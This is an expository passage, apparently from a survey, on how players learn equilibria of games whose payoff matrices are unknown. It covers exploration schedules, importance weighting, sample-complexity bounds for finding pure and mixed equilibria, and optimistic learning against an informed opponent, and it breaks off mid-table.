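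Wu and colleagues apply their theory of beliefs and strategies to finite games in a short extension. Any neighbourhood of a mixed profile, however small, contains profiles that give every combination of actions a positive probability. Incorrect payoffs differ from the true ones for at least one combination, so they cannot fit the data throughout the neighbourhood. Wu and colleagues conclude that local exploration guarantees that players reach a complete-information equilibrium.

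Their argument for this conclusion has a small gap. It relies on a theorem whose conditions are sufficient but not necessary for play to stay near a fixed point, so play may stay near a fixed point that violates them. The gap closes if the trials continue, because the evidence against a false candidate keeps growing. Wu and colleagues show that a false candidate's probability falls exponentially at a rate equal to the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, the average amount by which one observation lowers the logarithm of the candidate's odds relative to the truth.

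Suppose B pays off against L with probability 0.6 in the true matrix and 0.4 in a false candidate, and all other cells are the same. Each sample of (B, L) then lowers the log odds of the false candidate by 0.081 on average. At λ = 0.1, such samples come in 4.75 percent of rounds, so these odds fall tenfold about every 600 rounds. The beliefs in the original example are more extreme, with B either always paying 0 or always paying 1, so one sample is enough to rule out the false candidate. The row player gets that sample after 21 rounds on average.

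### Continuous games and the need for concave payoffs

Where players choose a quantity or a price, a nearby strategy is a nearby action. A firm that produces 0.51 instead of 0.5 learns about outputs close to 0.5, and what it learns about distant ones depends on the shape of its payoff function. Wu and colleagues state in their Proposition 3 when this is enough. A fixed point is a complete-information equilibrium if it meets two conditions:

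- *Local consistency:* every candidate parameter that still has positive probability predicts the same payoffs as the true one, at the fixed point and at all strategies in some neighbourhood of it.
- *Concavity:* under each of these candidates, every player's payoff is a concave function of his own strategy, meaning that its graph never bends upwards.

At a fixed point, each player maximises his expected payoff under the shared belief. Near that point, his expected payoff equals his true payoff, so his strategy is at least a local maximum of his true payoff. The true payoff is concave in his own strategy, so a local maximum is also global and he is playing a true best reply. The argument changes only one player's strategy at a time, so the expected and true payoffs need to agree only for unilateral changes, which is weaker than the condition requires.

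Local exploration makes the first condition hold, because any candidate that fits at the fixed point but not around it fails once the players vary their strategies. In the Cournot example, if one firm raises its output from 0.5 to 0.6, total output becomes 1.1, and the two formulas predict average prices of 0.9 and 0.7. The players drop the false formula, and play moves to the true equilibrium.

Exploration cannot bring about the second condition. An example with one player shows what goes wrong without it. Suppose he picks a number between 0 and 3. His payoff rises in a straight line from 0 at 0 to 1 at 1, then falls back to 0 at 2. He thinks that beyond 2 the payoff either stays at 0 or rises again to reach 2 at 3. The second possibility is true, but he gives it a probability of only 30 percent. He therefore expects 0.6 from choosing 3 and settles on 1. When he tries 0.9 and 1.1 he earns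 less, as both possibilities predict, so he can repeat such trials forever without learning that he could double his payoff. Wu and colleagues note that in such cases players have to try strategies for which the remaining possibilities predict different payoffs, and these may be far from the strategies they currently play.

Finite games avoid both parts of the problem because a player's payoff is linear, and therefore concave, in their own mixed strategy, and a trial plays the distant action directly.

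Exploring less slows learning more in the Cournot game than in a finite game. When a Cournot firm moves its output by d, the prices predicted by the two formulas differ by 2d. Smaller moves are harder to detect through the noise, so the number of rounds needed to tell the formulas apart grows like 1/d². In a finite game, lowering λ makes trials rarer but leaves each one as informative as before, so the number of rounds grows only like 1/λ. In both settings, the total expected loss from exploring is about the same for large and small trials. A Cournot firm that assigns probability one half to each formula expects to lose 2d² a round by moving d away from 0.5, and multiplying this by a number of rounds proportional to 1/d² cancels the d². In a finite game, a player who needs 185 samples of an action whose payoff is 0.5 below that of his best action loses 92.5 in total, whether he spreads the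 samples over 4,000 rounds or 40,000.

### What permanent trials cost

The others may change their strategies, so a player doesn't know when he has learned enough, and many rules therefore keep the trials going. If λ is constant, the players' behaviour is always a mixture of their intended strategies and noise. If n players intend an exact equilibrium and all payoffs lie between 0 and 1, the others' trials add at most (n − 1)λ to what a player could gain by switching, and his own trials lower his payoff by at most λ. Their behaviour is therefore an ε-equilibrium with ε at most nλ.

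The possible gain is often smaller than the bound. At (B, R) in the example game with λ = 0.1, the bound is 0.2, but by the earlier arithmetic neither player could gain more than 0.045. On average the column player gets 0.905 a round instead of 1. The row player still gets 0.5, because he gains as much when the column player tries L as he loses by trying T himself.

Foster and Young note that experimentation slightly distorts the intended probabilities, so their theorem needs an upper limit on λ that depends on ε.

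Players can still play some equilibria exactly despite their random trials. In Matching Pennies, a player who intends to show each side half the time still does so if he makes his trials with a fair coin. In the mixed equilibrium of the Battle of the Sexes, the husband should choose film 1 with probability 1/3. With λ = 0.1, he can intend a probability of about 0.315, and his trials raise it to 1/3. Players can make this adjustment whenever the equilibrium gives every action a probability of at least λ/m. A constant λ therefore prevents them from exactly playing equilibria that leave out some actions, including every pure one.

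Players who care about their payoffs may also decline to explore. Wu and colleagues leave open when such players would explore. On their public platform, a firm that varies its output bears the loss alone, while everyone gets the information. In the Cournot example, learning the true price formula lowers each firm's profit from 0.5 to about 0.44. If the price were 4 − 3Q, learning it would raise each firm's profit to about 0.59. So a firm that assigns each formula probability one half expects to earn about 0.52 after finding out, slightly more than it earns now. If it is patient enough, it will explore and end up worse off.

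### Trials that fade

To approach an exact equilibrium, players can make their trials rarer over time. Suppose that in round t each player plays his other action with probability t^(−γ), which falls faster when γ is larger. The limit on how fast this probability may fall comes from the *Borel–Cantelli lemma*, as did the earlier comparison of 1/t and 1/t². With probability one, only finitely many events in a sequence happen if their probabilities have a finite sum, and infinitely many happen if the sum is infinite and the events are independent.

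The sum of t^(−γ) over all rounds is infinite exactly when γ is at most 1, so a player's own trials recur for ever up to that limit. Two players make trials in the same round with probability t^(−2γ), and these joint trials recur for ever only if γ is at most 1/2. In the first million rounds the expected numbers are roughly as follows:

| γ | Trials by one player | Rounds in which both make a trial |
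|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 42,000 | 2,000 |
| 1/2 | 2,000 | 14 |
| 1 | 14 | 1.6 |

When k players must make trials in the same round, γ can be at most 1/k. Ten players who want to fill in every entry of their matrices need a γ of 1/10 or less. Even at 1/10, after a million rounds each player would still be making a trial in about a quarter of rounds. If they only need to check a pure equilibrium, γ can be as high as 1 and the necessary trials will still continue.

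The lemma guarantees infinitely many trials, but players may still make far too few in any game that people could play. At γ = 1 the expected number of trials grows like the logarithm of the number of rounds, so a player would need about 10^80 rounds to make 185 trials. At γ = 1/2 the player would need about 8,700 rounds. But the number of joint trials at γ = 1/2 grows as slowly as the number of a single player's trials at γ = 1, so players who need joint trials to learn their matrices would also wait about 10^80 rounds for 185 of them.

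### Comparing actions without seeing the opponent

A player who sees the others' actions can sort his payoffs by cell of the payoff matrix. Under own-payoff feedback he cannot, and a plain average for each action may mislead him if the others change their behaviour when he changes his. Suppose the row player intends T for 100 rounds while the column player plays L, then intends B for 100 rounds while the column player plays R. In each half he plays his other action in 5 percent of rounds. T earns 0.5 per round in 95 rounds against L and 0 in 5 rounds against R, an average of 0.475. B earns 1 per round in 5 rounds against L and 0.5 in 95 rounds against R, an average of 0.525. The averages differ by only 0.05, although B earns 0.5 more than T against either column action.

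*Importance weighting* corrects this. In each round, the player estimates the payoff of every action. He divides the payoff of the action he played by the probability with which he chose it, and records 0 for every other action. Since he plays action a with probability x(a), dividing by x(a) makes up for the rounds in which he records 0. The estimate is therefore *unbiased*, meaning that on average it equals the payoff a would have brought in that round. This holds whatever the other players do, as long as they don't know his draw when they choose. In the 200 rounds above, the expected weighted averages are 0.25 for T and 0.75 for B, which is the right difference.

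The correction divides by the probability of the action played, so every action needs a positive probability. The estimate becomes noisy when that probability is small. Against L, the row player's estimate for B is 20 in one round out of twenty and 0 in the rest. Its mean is 1, the correct payoff, but its variance is 19. In general the variance can be as large as 1/x(a), and with a guaranteed minimum probability of λ/m on each action it is at most m/λ. The row player needs 1,900 rounds to bring the standard error of the average estimate for B down to 0.1. A plain average over his trials of B would have been exactly right after the first one, because B always pays 1 against L. Weighting is therefore less precise than a plain average when the opponent keeps playing the same action, but it keeps the estimates correct on average when the opponent changes actions.

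This variance grows over time if the player tries an action less and less often. If x(a) falls like t^(−γ), the variance of a single estimate can grow like t^γ, and the variance of the average over n rounds is then about n^(γ−1)/(1 + γ). It shrinks to zero if γ is below 1. At γ = 1 it stays near 1/2, so the player's weighted average doesn't converge even though he tries the action infinitely many times.

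A player doesn't need weights if he holds his strategy fixed for a period, makes his trials at a constant rate and compares average payoffs only within that period. Foster and Young's regret testing relies on this.

### Whether the players learn the matrix

Wu and colleagues say in a footnote that their conclusion about finite games agrees with earlier work on unknown payoffs. They cite five papers and write that the algorithms in them sample off-equilibrium actions with small probability "to learn the payoff matrices". That description is inaccurate for most of the cited work.

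It comes closest to Foster and Young, whose players do make rare random trials. But such a player estimates the average payoff of each action against whatever the other players are currently doing. He sees only his own payoffs, so he can't tell which matrix entry each one belongs to. He doesn't need to, because his gain from switching depends only on these averages. In the game with ten players and two actions each, a player's matrix has 1,024 entries, but he needs only two averages to know whether he is playing a best reply. These averages go out of date when another player changes his strategy, whereas a matrix entry stays correct.

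*Regret-based continuous-time dynamics*, the 2003 paper by Hart and Mas-Colell on the list, extends the analysis of regret-driven play from separate rounds to continuous time. It is not the paper that introduced uncoupled rules. It contains simpler proofs of known results about no-regret play and correlated equilibria, and a new result on two-person potential games, in which a single function tracks what every player gains by changing his own action. None of these results is about estimating a matrix. The cited paper by Marden, Arslan and Shamma (2007) is also about regret-based rules, for weakly acyclic games.

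The players in the remaining two papers don't need trials. In *Fast Convergence of Regularized Learning in Games* (Syrgkanis, Luo and colleagues, 2015), each player sees, after every round, the expected payoff that each of his actions would have had against the others' mixed strategies. The players' learning rules give extra weight to the most recent round. With a suitable step size, a player's average regret falls like T^(−3/4) over T rounds, faster than the usual 1/√T. Play approaches the set of *coarse correlated equilibria*, in which no player gains by committing in advance to one fixed action. This set is larger than the set of correlated equilibria, and play can approach it without approaching a Nash equilibrium. Syrgkanis and colleagues leave open whether regret can fall similarly fast when players see only the others' moves.

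*Learning in Games* (2016) points out that this feedback is generous, since even a player who knew all the others' mixed strategies could not in general compute the expected payoffs when there are many players. The paper's own results need only the payoffs that a player's actions would have had against the actions the others actually took. This still requires a payoff for every action, including those he did not try.

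Daskalakis, Deckelbaum and Kim, in *Near-Optimal No-Regret Algorithms for Zero-Sum Games*, give two players the same generous feedback. Their rule brings the average payoffs to the value of the game at a rate of about (log T)/T, and they prove that no rule for players who start without their matrices can do better than order 1/T. To try to keep players from reconstructing the whole matrix, they let each player store only a fixed number of past payoff vectors and strategies.

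Without that restriction the problem would be easy. When the column player uses a single action, the payoff vector that the row player sees is one full column of his matrix. After the column player has played each action once, the row player knows the whole matrix and can compute his equilibrium strategy and play it from then on. Daskalakis and colleagues consider such protocols of limited interest when the players are many and far apart. Players who see only noisy payoffs from the cells they visit can follow the same plan, but they need rounds of play to estimate each entry.

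## Estimating the payoff matrix first and solving it afterwards

Players who are willing to cooperate can first learn the game by sampling every cell equally often and averaging the payoffs they get in each. They then compute an equilibrium of the game with these averages as its payoffs, and play it in every later round. In a zero-sum game the computation is a linear program, which a computer solves quickly, but in other games it can be very slow.

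This works because small errors in the payoffs cause only small errors in the incentives. Suppose every estimated entry is within ε of the true one. An expected payoff is a weighted average of entries, so it is also within ε, whatever mixed strategies the players use. Let u be the row player's true expected payoff, û the estimated one, and (x, y) an equilibrium of the estimated game. For any other strategy x′ of the row player,

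u(x′, y) ≤ û(x′, y) + ε ≤ û(x, y) + ε ≤ u(x, y) + 2ε.

The first and last steps follow from the accuracy of the estimates, and the middle step holds because x is a best reply to y in the estimated game. The same argument works for the column player, so (x, y) is a 2ε-equilibrium of the true game.

The factor of 2 is necessary. If T's true payoff is 0.5 + ε and B's is 0.5 − ε, the estimates may put both at 0.5, and a row player who then picks B loses 2ε. The result also does not guarantee that the players are near a true equilibrium. In the earlier game with payoffs of 500, an error of ε/2 in one entry is enough to make (Up, Left) an equilibrium of the estimated game.

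### The number of rounds and the need for coordination

Suppose the payoffs lie between 0 and 1 and the players want an ε-equilibrium with probability at least 1 − δ. It is enough to estimate every entry to within ε/2. The two players' matrices in an m×n game have 2mn entries in total, and by Hoeffding's inequality, sampling each cell (2/ε²) ln(4mn/δ) times gives this accuracy with the required probability. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the two-by-two example game takes 1,154 samples per cell, or about 4,600 rounds. A ten-by-ten game takes about 1,800 samples per cell, or 180,000 rounds. Most of the increase comes from the number of cells, since the logarithm grows slowly. Halving ε quadruples the number of rounds for both games.

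Players who follow a schedule that goes through the cells in turn sample every cell equally often. In the example game, they get 185 samples of each of the four cells in 740 rounds, whereas they would need about 74,000 rounds to get that many samples of (B, R) alone if they stayed near (T, L). They could instead choose actions uniformly at random, which requires no schedule and takes slightly more rounds, but they would still have to agree on when to stop.

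The players also need to share the payoffs they observe. Under observed-action feedback, each player can estimate only his own matrix, and in most games he needs the other's as well to compute an equilibrium. If they tell each other their payoffs, their rule is no longer uncoupled. They must also choose the same equilibrium. If the wife in the Battle of the Sexes computes the equilibrium where both see film 1 and the husband computes the one where both see film 2, they go to different films and both get 0.

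Zero-sum games are easier because the players don't have to share their estimates. If each player estimates every payoff to within ε and plays the strategy that guarantees him the most in his estimated game, he is guaranteed at least the true value of the game to him, minus 2ε. Neither player can then gain more than 4ε by switching strategies.

### Finding a pure equilibrium from fewer samples

Sampling every cell equally is wasteful if the game has a pure equilibrium. Maiti, Boczar and colleagues (2023), in *Near-Optimal Pure Exploration in Matrix Games*, give the example of two firms that sell the same product at a low or a high price. The entries are the expected change in the first firm's share of customers:

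| | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| **Low** | 0 | 0.25 |
| **High** | −0.25 | 0 |

In a zero-sum game, a cell is a pure equilibrium if its payoff is the highest in its column and the lowest in its row. The firms can confirm that (Low, Low) is a pure equilibrium by comparing its payoff with only those of its two unilateral deviations, −0.25 and 0.25.

*Identify the Nash Equilibrium in Static Games with Random Payoffs* (Zhou, Li and Zhu, 2017) gives a lower bound on the number of samples needed. Any method that errs with probability at most δ must sample every other cell in the equilibrium's row and column a number of times at least proportional to ln(1/δ) divided by the square of the gap between that cell's payoff and the equilibrium's. In a 100-by-100 game where every gap is 0.1, these 198 cells need on the order of 100 samples each, or about 20,000 in total, compared with a million if all 10,000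 cells are sampled that often.

The players don't know at first which row and column contain the equilibrium, so LUCB-G, a method by Zhou and colleagues, splits the game into m + n smaller problems of finding the lowest cell in each row and the highest in each column. It first samples every cell once. If the averages then contain a pure equilibrium, it next samples from that cell's row and column. Otherwise, it samples from the unresolved row and column it has examined least. Within a row, it samples the cell with the lowest average, the cell whose confidence interval makes it the strongest rival, and a third cell chosen by a standard rule that keeps any cell from being neglected. It samples columns the same way, with highest in place of lowest.

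LUCB-G stops when the confidence intervals separate one cell from every other cell in its row and column, and it reports that cell as the equilibrium. It also stops if the intervals settle the comparisons in every row and column and no cell qualifies, and then reports that the game has no pure equilibrium. Either answer is wrong with probability at most δ. As δ shrinks, the number of samples in the equilibrium's row and column grows at the rate of the lower bound, while the expected number elsewhere stays bounded.

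Zhou and colleagues also propose a *racing* method, which samples all remaining cells in every round and drops those it no longer needs. Even a cell that is clearly not an equilibrium may be needed for comparison with other cells. If the method dropped the top left cell of a two-by-two game for not being the lowest in its row, it could no longer tell whether the cell below it is the highest in its column. Racing therefore drops a cell only once it has found that the cell is neither the lowest in its row nor the highest in its column. In Matching Pennies every cell fails just one of these tests, so the method needs an additional rule that recognises such cycles and drops all their cells together. Zhou and colleagues prove that racing is correct with probability at least 1 − δ and that it stops with at least that probability, but they give no bound on the number of samples it takes.

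In tests on two five-by-five games with random payoffs of 0 or 1, one with a pure equilibrium and one without, both methods needed fewer samples than a baseline that sampled every cell in every round.

In larger games, the bounded number of samples that LUCB-G takes elsewhere can make up most of the total. Maiti and colleagues point out that this number can grow like the number of cells, m × n, when the lower bound grows only like m + n. Their method, Midsearch, discards half of the rows or half of the columns at a time. To discard rows, it estimates a payoff near the median of each column from a few random cells, picks the column with the lowest estimate, samples that column thoroughly and drops the half of the rows with the lower payoffs there. The equilibrium row is kept because its payoff is at least the equilibrium value in every column, while at least half of the rows have clearly lower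 payoffs in the chosen column. Midsearch matches the lower bound up to logarithmic factors.

In experiments by Maiti and colleagues, each method got about 170,000 samples for a 32-by-32 game. Uniform sampling found the equilibrium in 99 of 300 runs, LUCB-G in 121, and two copies of Exp3-IX, a no-regret rule that learns from a player's own payoffs, in 282. In games with 1,024 actions per player, Midsearch still nearly always found the equilibrium, while Tsallis-INF, a stronger no-regret rule, did worse as the smallest gap shrank from 0.1 to 0.0125. Maiti and colleagues had designed these games to mislead no-regret rules. However, no-regret rules don't require the players to follow a joint plan, and *Instance-Dependent Regret Bounds for Learning Two-Player Zero-Sum Games with Bandit Feedback* (Ito, Luo and colleagues, 2025) proves that two players who both use Tsallis-INF find a pure equilibrium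 with at most about √max(m, n) times the optimal number of samples.

### Exploring and then committing

Players who earn payoffs while they learn must decide when to stop sampling. *Two-Player Zero-Sum Games with Bandit Feedback* (Yılmaz and Dimitrakakis, 2025) studies this problem in zero-sum games with a unique pure equilibrium, assuming that one controller chooses both players' actions. Its simplest method, *explore-then-commit*, samples each cell k times and then plays the pure equilibrium of the estimated matrix for the remaining rounds. A larger k means more rounds on bad cells but a lower risk of committing to one.

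Let Δ be the sum of what the two players could gain by leaving a wrong cell, and σ the size of the noise. After k samples, the wrong cell looks like an equilibrium with probability at most e^(−kΔ²/16σ²). If only one wrong cell is possible and the game lasts N rounds, Yılmaz and Dimitrakakis recommend

k = (16σ²/Δ²) ln(Δ²N/16σ²).

With σ = 0.5 and 10,000 rounds, the formula gives about 100 samples per cell for Δ = 0.5 and 2,900 for Δ = 0.05. The players can't use it directly because they don't know Δ.

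*Pair elimination* avoids the problem. It starts with a large guess for Δ, samples every remaining pair of actions often enough for that guess, drops the pairs that are not approximate equilibria of the estimated matrix, halves the guess and repeats. Unlike racing, it can drop a pair at its first failure because it assumes that a pure equilibrium exists. If a wrong pair gives the row player less than the equilibrium does, the row player can always do better by switching to the equilibrium row in the same column. When the estimates are accurate, the algorithm never drops the pair formed by that row and column before it drops the wrong pair.

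Yılmaz and Dimitrakakis prove that the loss from a wrong pair of actions grows only like log(NΔ²)/Δ. They call their bound tighter than the one Ito and colleagues give for Tsallis-INF, but it has one such term for every wrong pair, while the Tsallis-INF bound has one term for each action outside the equilibrium. In a ten-by-ten game, that is 99 terms against 18.

In their main simulations, of two-by-two games over 10,000 rounds, elimination lost less than both explore-then-commit and Tsallis-INF, especially when the gaps were small. A variant that gives extra samples to the pairs most likely to be the equilibrium did even better in larger games. But the setup favours elimination, because they drew k for explore-then-commit at random between 100 and 2,500, and at 2,500 the players explore for the whole game. Tsallis-INF also works without the common controller that elimination relies on.

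### Mixed equilibria and the gaps that make them hard

When the equilibrium is mixed, the players must also find the right probabilities. Maiti, Jamieson and Ratliff (2023), in *Instance-dependent Sample Complexity Bounds for Zero-sum Matrix Games*, note that in the worst case any method for finding an ε-equilibrium needs on the order of 1/ε² samples. They then ask which games need fewer, using *instance-dependent* bounds, which depend on the particular matrix.

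Take a two-by-two zero-sum game with a in the top left cell, b in the top right, c in the bottom left and d in the bottom right. Three quantities decide how hard it is:

- Δ_min is the smallest difference between two cells in the same row or column. The players need about 1/Δ_min² samples per cell to learn whether the equilibrium is mixed at all.
- D = a − b − c + d measures how strongly the right action depends on what the opponent does. An error of η in the entries shifts the equilibrium probabilities by about η/|D|, so a small D makes them hard to pin down.
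- Δ_m2 measures how much a shifted probability costs. It is the larger of two numbers, the smaller of the two differences within rows and the smaller of the two differences within columns.

Up to constants and logarithms, finding an ε-equilibrium takes the larger of 1/Δ_min² and Δ_m2²/(ε²D²) samples per cell, and never more than 1/ε². To reach this rate, Maiti and colleagues adjust the estimates slightly before solving, so that each player's probabilities err in the direction that reduces his payoff less.

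Players need far fewer samples if they only want their average payoff to be within ε of the value of the game. Suppose both players of Matching Pennies show heads 51 percent of the time, and the row player gets 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. He averages 0.5002, only 0.0002 above the value, but he could get 0.51 by always showing heads. The payoff error is D times the product of the two players' errors in probability, here 2 × 0.01 × 0.01, so it shrinks much faster than the gain from deviating. For this weaker goal, Maiti and colleagues replace the rate Δ_m2²/(ε²D²) with 1/(ε|D|). In this game, with ε = 0.01, that lowers the rate from 2,500 to 50 samples per cell.

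With more than two rows, the players also have to find out which two belong in the mixture. This takes about 1/Δ_g² samples per cell, where Δ_g is the rescaled amount by which the best of the other rows falls short of the value. If the game has several equilibria, these gaps are zero and the rate returns to 1/ε². Maiti and colleagues left open the case of more than two columns. *An LP-Based Approach for Bilinear Saddle Point Problem* (Jiang and Zhang, 2026) covers zero-sum games of any size, with one or several equilibria. Its method repeatedly solves linear programs on the sampled payoffs, first to find the actions an equilibrium uses and then to compute the equilibrium on them. The number of samples grows like 1/ε, where ε bounds the bias of the estimate, and also grows as certain constants of the matrix shrink.

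### How many cells players need when payoffs are exact

The number of samples needed depends on both the noise in the payoffs and the number of cells. In *Learning Equilibria of Games via Payoff Queries*, Fearnley, Gairing and colleagues (2015) study the effect of the number of cells alone. Their algorithm queries a cell and receives both players' exact payoffs, so it never needs to query the same cell twice. They count the queries needed for two-player games with k actions per player.

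The algorithm may need to know the payoffs in all k² cells to find an exact equilibrium, even in a zero-sum game. The hard case is a version of Matching Pennies with k actions per player, in which the row player wins 1 if the actions match and loses 1 otherwise. When every payoff is changed by a tiny amount, the only equilibrium uses all the actions, and its exact probabilities depend on every payoff.

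Finding an approximate equilibrium can take far fewer queries. When each player has k actions and payoffs lie between 0 and 1, the algorithm finds a ½-equilibrium by querying 2k − 1 cells. It queries all of row 1 to find the column player's best reply, j, and then the rest of column j to find the row player's best reply, b. The column player plays j, and the row player plays row 1 and row b with equal probability. Row b is a best reply to j, and j is a best reply to row 1, so each player is using a best reply at least half the time and can gain at most ½ on average by switching. With 100 actions each, this takes 199 of the 10,000 cells.

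A ½-equilibrium is a weak result, because a player may be giving up half of the payoff range. An accuracy of 1 − 1/k requires no queries, because both players can choose uniformly at random. An accuracy of order 1/log k requires at least on the order of k log k queries. Fearnley and colleagues leave open how the number of queries grows for small constant values of ε.

In zero-sum games, the number of cells to query depends on how many actions the equilibria use. Maiti, Boczar and colleagues (2023) observe in *Query-Efficient Algorithm to Find all Nash Equilibria* that cells outside both the rows and the columns used in equilibrium don't affect the set of equilibria. If the equilibria use at most s rows and s columns of an n×n matrix, their algorithm finds all of them by querying about n·s⁵ cells, ignoring logarithmic factors. This is fewer than all n² cells only if s is small. For n = 10,000,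 s must be below 10 even without the logarithms.

A *first-order query* is more informative. It is one round of the feedback that Syrgkanis and colleagues assume, in which each player learns the exact expected payoffs of all his actions against the other's mixture. Hadiji, Sachs and colleagues prove in *Towards Characterizing the First-order Query Complexity of Learning (Approximate) Nash Equilibria* that one such query can reveal the whole matrix if the entries come from a known countable set, such as the rational numbers. For example, suppose every entry is 0 or 1 and the column player chooses his three actions with probabilities 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7. A row with an expected payoff of 5/7 must then have entries 1, 0, 1, because 5 is 101 in binary.

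The trick requires exact expected payoffs, which noisy play does not provide. Suppose every entry is a chance of winning 1, known to be either 0.25 or 0.75, and the column player has ten actions with probabilities that halve from each to the next. Changing the last entry of a row then changes the row's average payoff by about 0.0005. The row player would need about 30 million rounds to detect this change from his average payoff. Sampling each of the row's ten entries 30 times would determine the whole row in 300 rounds.

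Hadiji and colleagues present the theorem mainly as a warning to other theorists, who often prove that a problem is hard by constructing matrices of zeros and ones. For matrices whose entries can be any number between −1 and 1, Hadiji and colleagues prove that finding an exact equilibrium of a K×K game takes at least K/2 − 1 first-order queries, about half the number needed to recover the entire matrix.

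## Learning the matrix while playing against an opponent who controls what is seen

Sampling the cells in turn requires both players to cooperate. In a zero-sum game the opponent gains whatever the learner loses, and his choice of column in each round limits which entries of the matrix the learner can see. Suppose the learner picks one of n rows, the opponent picks one of m columns, and after each round the learner sees the column and his own noisy payoff. The opponent may know the whole matrix and the learner's current mixed strategy, but not the row the learner will draw. He may follow any plan, including one that never uses some columns.

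### Nash regret

O'Donoghue and colleagues measure the learner's success by his *Nash regret* after T rounds,

R(T) = T·v − E[r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T],

where v is the value of the game, r_t is the payoff in round t and E stands for the expected total. A learner who knew the matrix could play an equilibrium strategy and would never have positive Nash regret. If the opponent plays badly and the learner profits from it, Nash regret is negative.

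External regret is at least as large as Nash regret, but it can be positive even when the learner is winning by a wide margin. *On the Limitations and Possibilities of Nash Regret Minimization* (Maiti, Jamieson and Ratliff, 2023) shows this with rock-paper-scissors, where a win pays 1 and a loss −1. If the opponent plays rock about a third of the time and paper the rest, paper and scissors are almost equally good replies, and the learner cannot tell which is slightly better. Over a million rounds, this forces an external regret of about 8 on any learner whose external regret is otherwise modest, even though he wins at least 233,000 points.

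### Constant trials and withheld columns

A learner who explores uniformly at a constant rate loses too much here. In the game where two firms each charge a low or a high price, (Low, Low) is the equilibrium and the value is 0. A learner who intends Low but explores at a rate of 0.1 charges High in 5 percent of rounds and loses 0.25 each time his rival charges Low. If the rival always does, the loss is 12,500 over a million rounds, and it doubles if the game is twice as long. If the learner instead tries High with probability 1/√t in round t, he does so about 2,000 times in a million rounds and loses about 500, and this loss grows like √T. Under either schedule, he learns nothing about his payoffs against High if the rival never charges it.

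The learner does not need to know a column that the opponent never plays. Removing a column from the opponent's choices never lowers the payoff that the learner can guarantee. Maiti and colleagues give the example of rock-paper-scissors against an opponent who never plays rock. If the learner plays rock with probability 1/3 and scissors with probability 2/3, he averages 1/3 a round against both paper and scissors, so he doesn't need to know his payoffs against rock.

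A game from O'Donoghue and colleagues shows what goes wrong when a learner keeps worrying about a hidden column:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Up** | r | 0 |
| **Down** | 0 | −1 |

The learner chooses the row and knows every payoff except r, which he thinks is equally likely to be 1 or −1. In fact r is 1, so Up is always better than Down. An opponent who knows this plays Right forever, so the learner never sees r. If he assumes that r is 1, he plays Up in every round and loses nothing.

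Posterior sampling, which led Kang's agents to run useful experiments, does badly in this game. In half the rounds the learner draws r = −1 and so plays each row with equal probability, which would be the right strategy if r were −1. He therefore plays Down in a quarter of all rounds and loses 1 each time. These rounds teach him nothing, because he already knew the payoff at (Down, Right). Over a million rounds he loses about 250,000.

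An opponent can also avoid playing a column until the learner has settled on a strategy that does badly against it. But the learner gets an observation each time the opponent plays that column, so the advantage lasts only until the learner has learned a few of its cells.

### Optimism

These considerations suggest treating every poorly known cell as if it paid as much as it plausibly could. O'Donoghue and colleagues adapt this principle, *optimism in the face of uncertainty*, from the slot-machine problem. For each cell the learner computes an upper confidence bound,

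U(i, j) = (average payoff so far) + √(2 ln(2T²nm)/N(i, j)),

where N(i, j) counts the visits to the cell, or is 1 if there have been none. He then plays an equilibrium strategy of the matrix U. The payoffs lie between 0 and 1, and the second term, the *bonus*, exceeds 1 in a cell without visits. A column that the opponent has never played therefore looks harmless, and the learner ignores it. If the opponent has played a column only against one row, the other rows look attractive there, and the learner tries them if that column threatens him.

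This works because, with high probability, every entry of U is at least the true one, so the value of U is at least v. The learner's strategy would earn at least that value against any column if U were the true matrix. His true expected payoff therefore falls short of v by at most the average difference between U and the true matrix in the cell played, which is at most twice that cell's bonus. So he can fall far short of v only when a cell he knows poorly is played, and that cell's bonus shrinks each time it is played.

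The kth visit to a cell adds regret on the order of 1/√k, so N visits add regret on the order of √N. The total is largest when the T rounds are spread evenly over the nm cells, and it is then about √(nmT), ignoring a logarithmic factor. This bound holds against every opponent.

The no-regret rule Exp3 ignores the opponent's actions but has a better theoretical guarantee, about √(nT), which does not depend on the number of columns. However, when O'Donoghue and colleagues ran 1,000 rounds of noisy rock-paper-scissors, averaged over 100 runs, Exp3 lost clearly to the optimistic rule in direct play. It also lost to *K-learning*, a Bayesian rule that gives actions higher scores when their payoffs are more uncertain. Posterior sampling did well against a copy of itself but badly against an opponent who knew the matrix and always chose the best reply.

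A further experiment used random games with ten rows and five columns, again for 1,000 rounds. In one condition "nature" drew the column from probabilities that changed every 50 rounds, and in the other an informed opponent always chose the worst column for the learner. Two naive methods treated the rows as ordinary slot machines and ignored the columns:

| Method | Nature: rounds with negative payoff | Nature: mean payoff | Informed opponent: rounds with negative payoff | Informed opponent: mean payoff |
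|---|---|---|---|---|
| Posterior sampling | 2.3% | 0.787 | 37.4% | 0.027 |
| Optimistic rule | 3.4% | 0.995 | 18.8% | 0.299 |
| K-learning | 0.7% | 0.935 | 5.1% | 0.421 |
| Exp3 | 9.0% | 1.092 | 19.5% | 0.180 |
| Naive posterior sampling | 15.9% | 1.159 | 100% | −1.703 |
| Naive optimism | 14.1% | 1.269 | 100% | −1.710 |

The naive methods earned the most against nature because they chose whatever currently had the highest payoff, but they lost to the informed opponent in every round. The experiments ran for only 1,000 rounds, so they give little evidence about how regret grows in long games. O'Donoghue and colleagues conjectured that no rule could achieve logarithmic regret against every opponent, even with constants that depend on the matrix.

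### When a single row is enough

Logarithmic regret is possible if the learner has a pure optimal strategy. Ito, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Learning in Games with Bandit Feedback*, compare the learner's payoffs with v*, the highest payoff that any single row can guarantee. In Matching Pennies v* is −1, the lowest possible payoff, but it equals the value of the game whenever the learner has a pure optimal strategy, as in every game with a pure equilibrium.

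Their rule, Maximin-UCB, computes upper confidence bounds as before but always plays a single row, the one whose lowest bound is highest. The best row's true payoffs are all at least v*, so its bounds are too, and the chosen row's bounds must also be at least v* in every column. If the opponent's column leads to a cell whose true payoff is v* − Δ, twice that cell's bonus must still be at least Δ. With the bonuses that Ito and colleagues use, the players can reach that cell at most about 24 ln T/Δ² times.

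For the two firms, Δ is 0.25 in the cell (High, Low). The learner visits this cell at most about 5,300 times in a million rounds and loses at most about 1,300. In a billion rounds he would lose at most about 2,000, compared with 12.5 million for constant trials at λ = 0.1. He stops trying High once he knows enough about it and tries it again only if the slowly growing logarithm raises its bound enough.

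This depends on seeing the opponent's actions. In the next game the payoffs in each cell are random draws of 1 or −1 with these means:

| | Left | Right |
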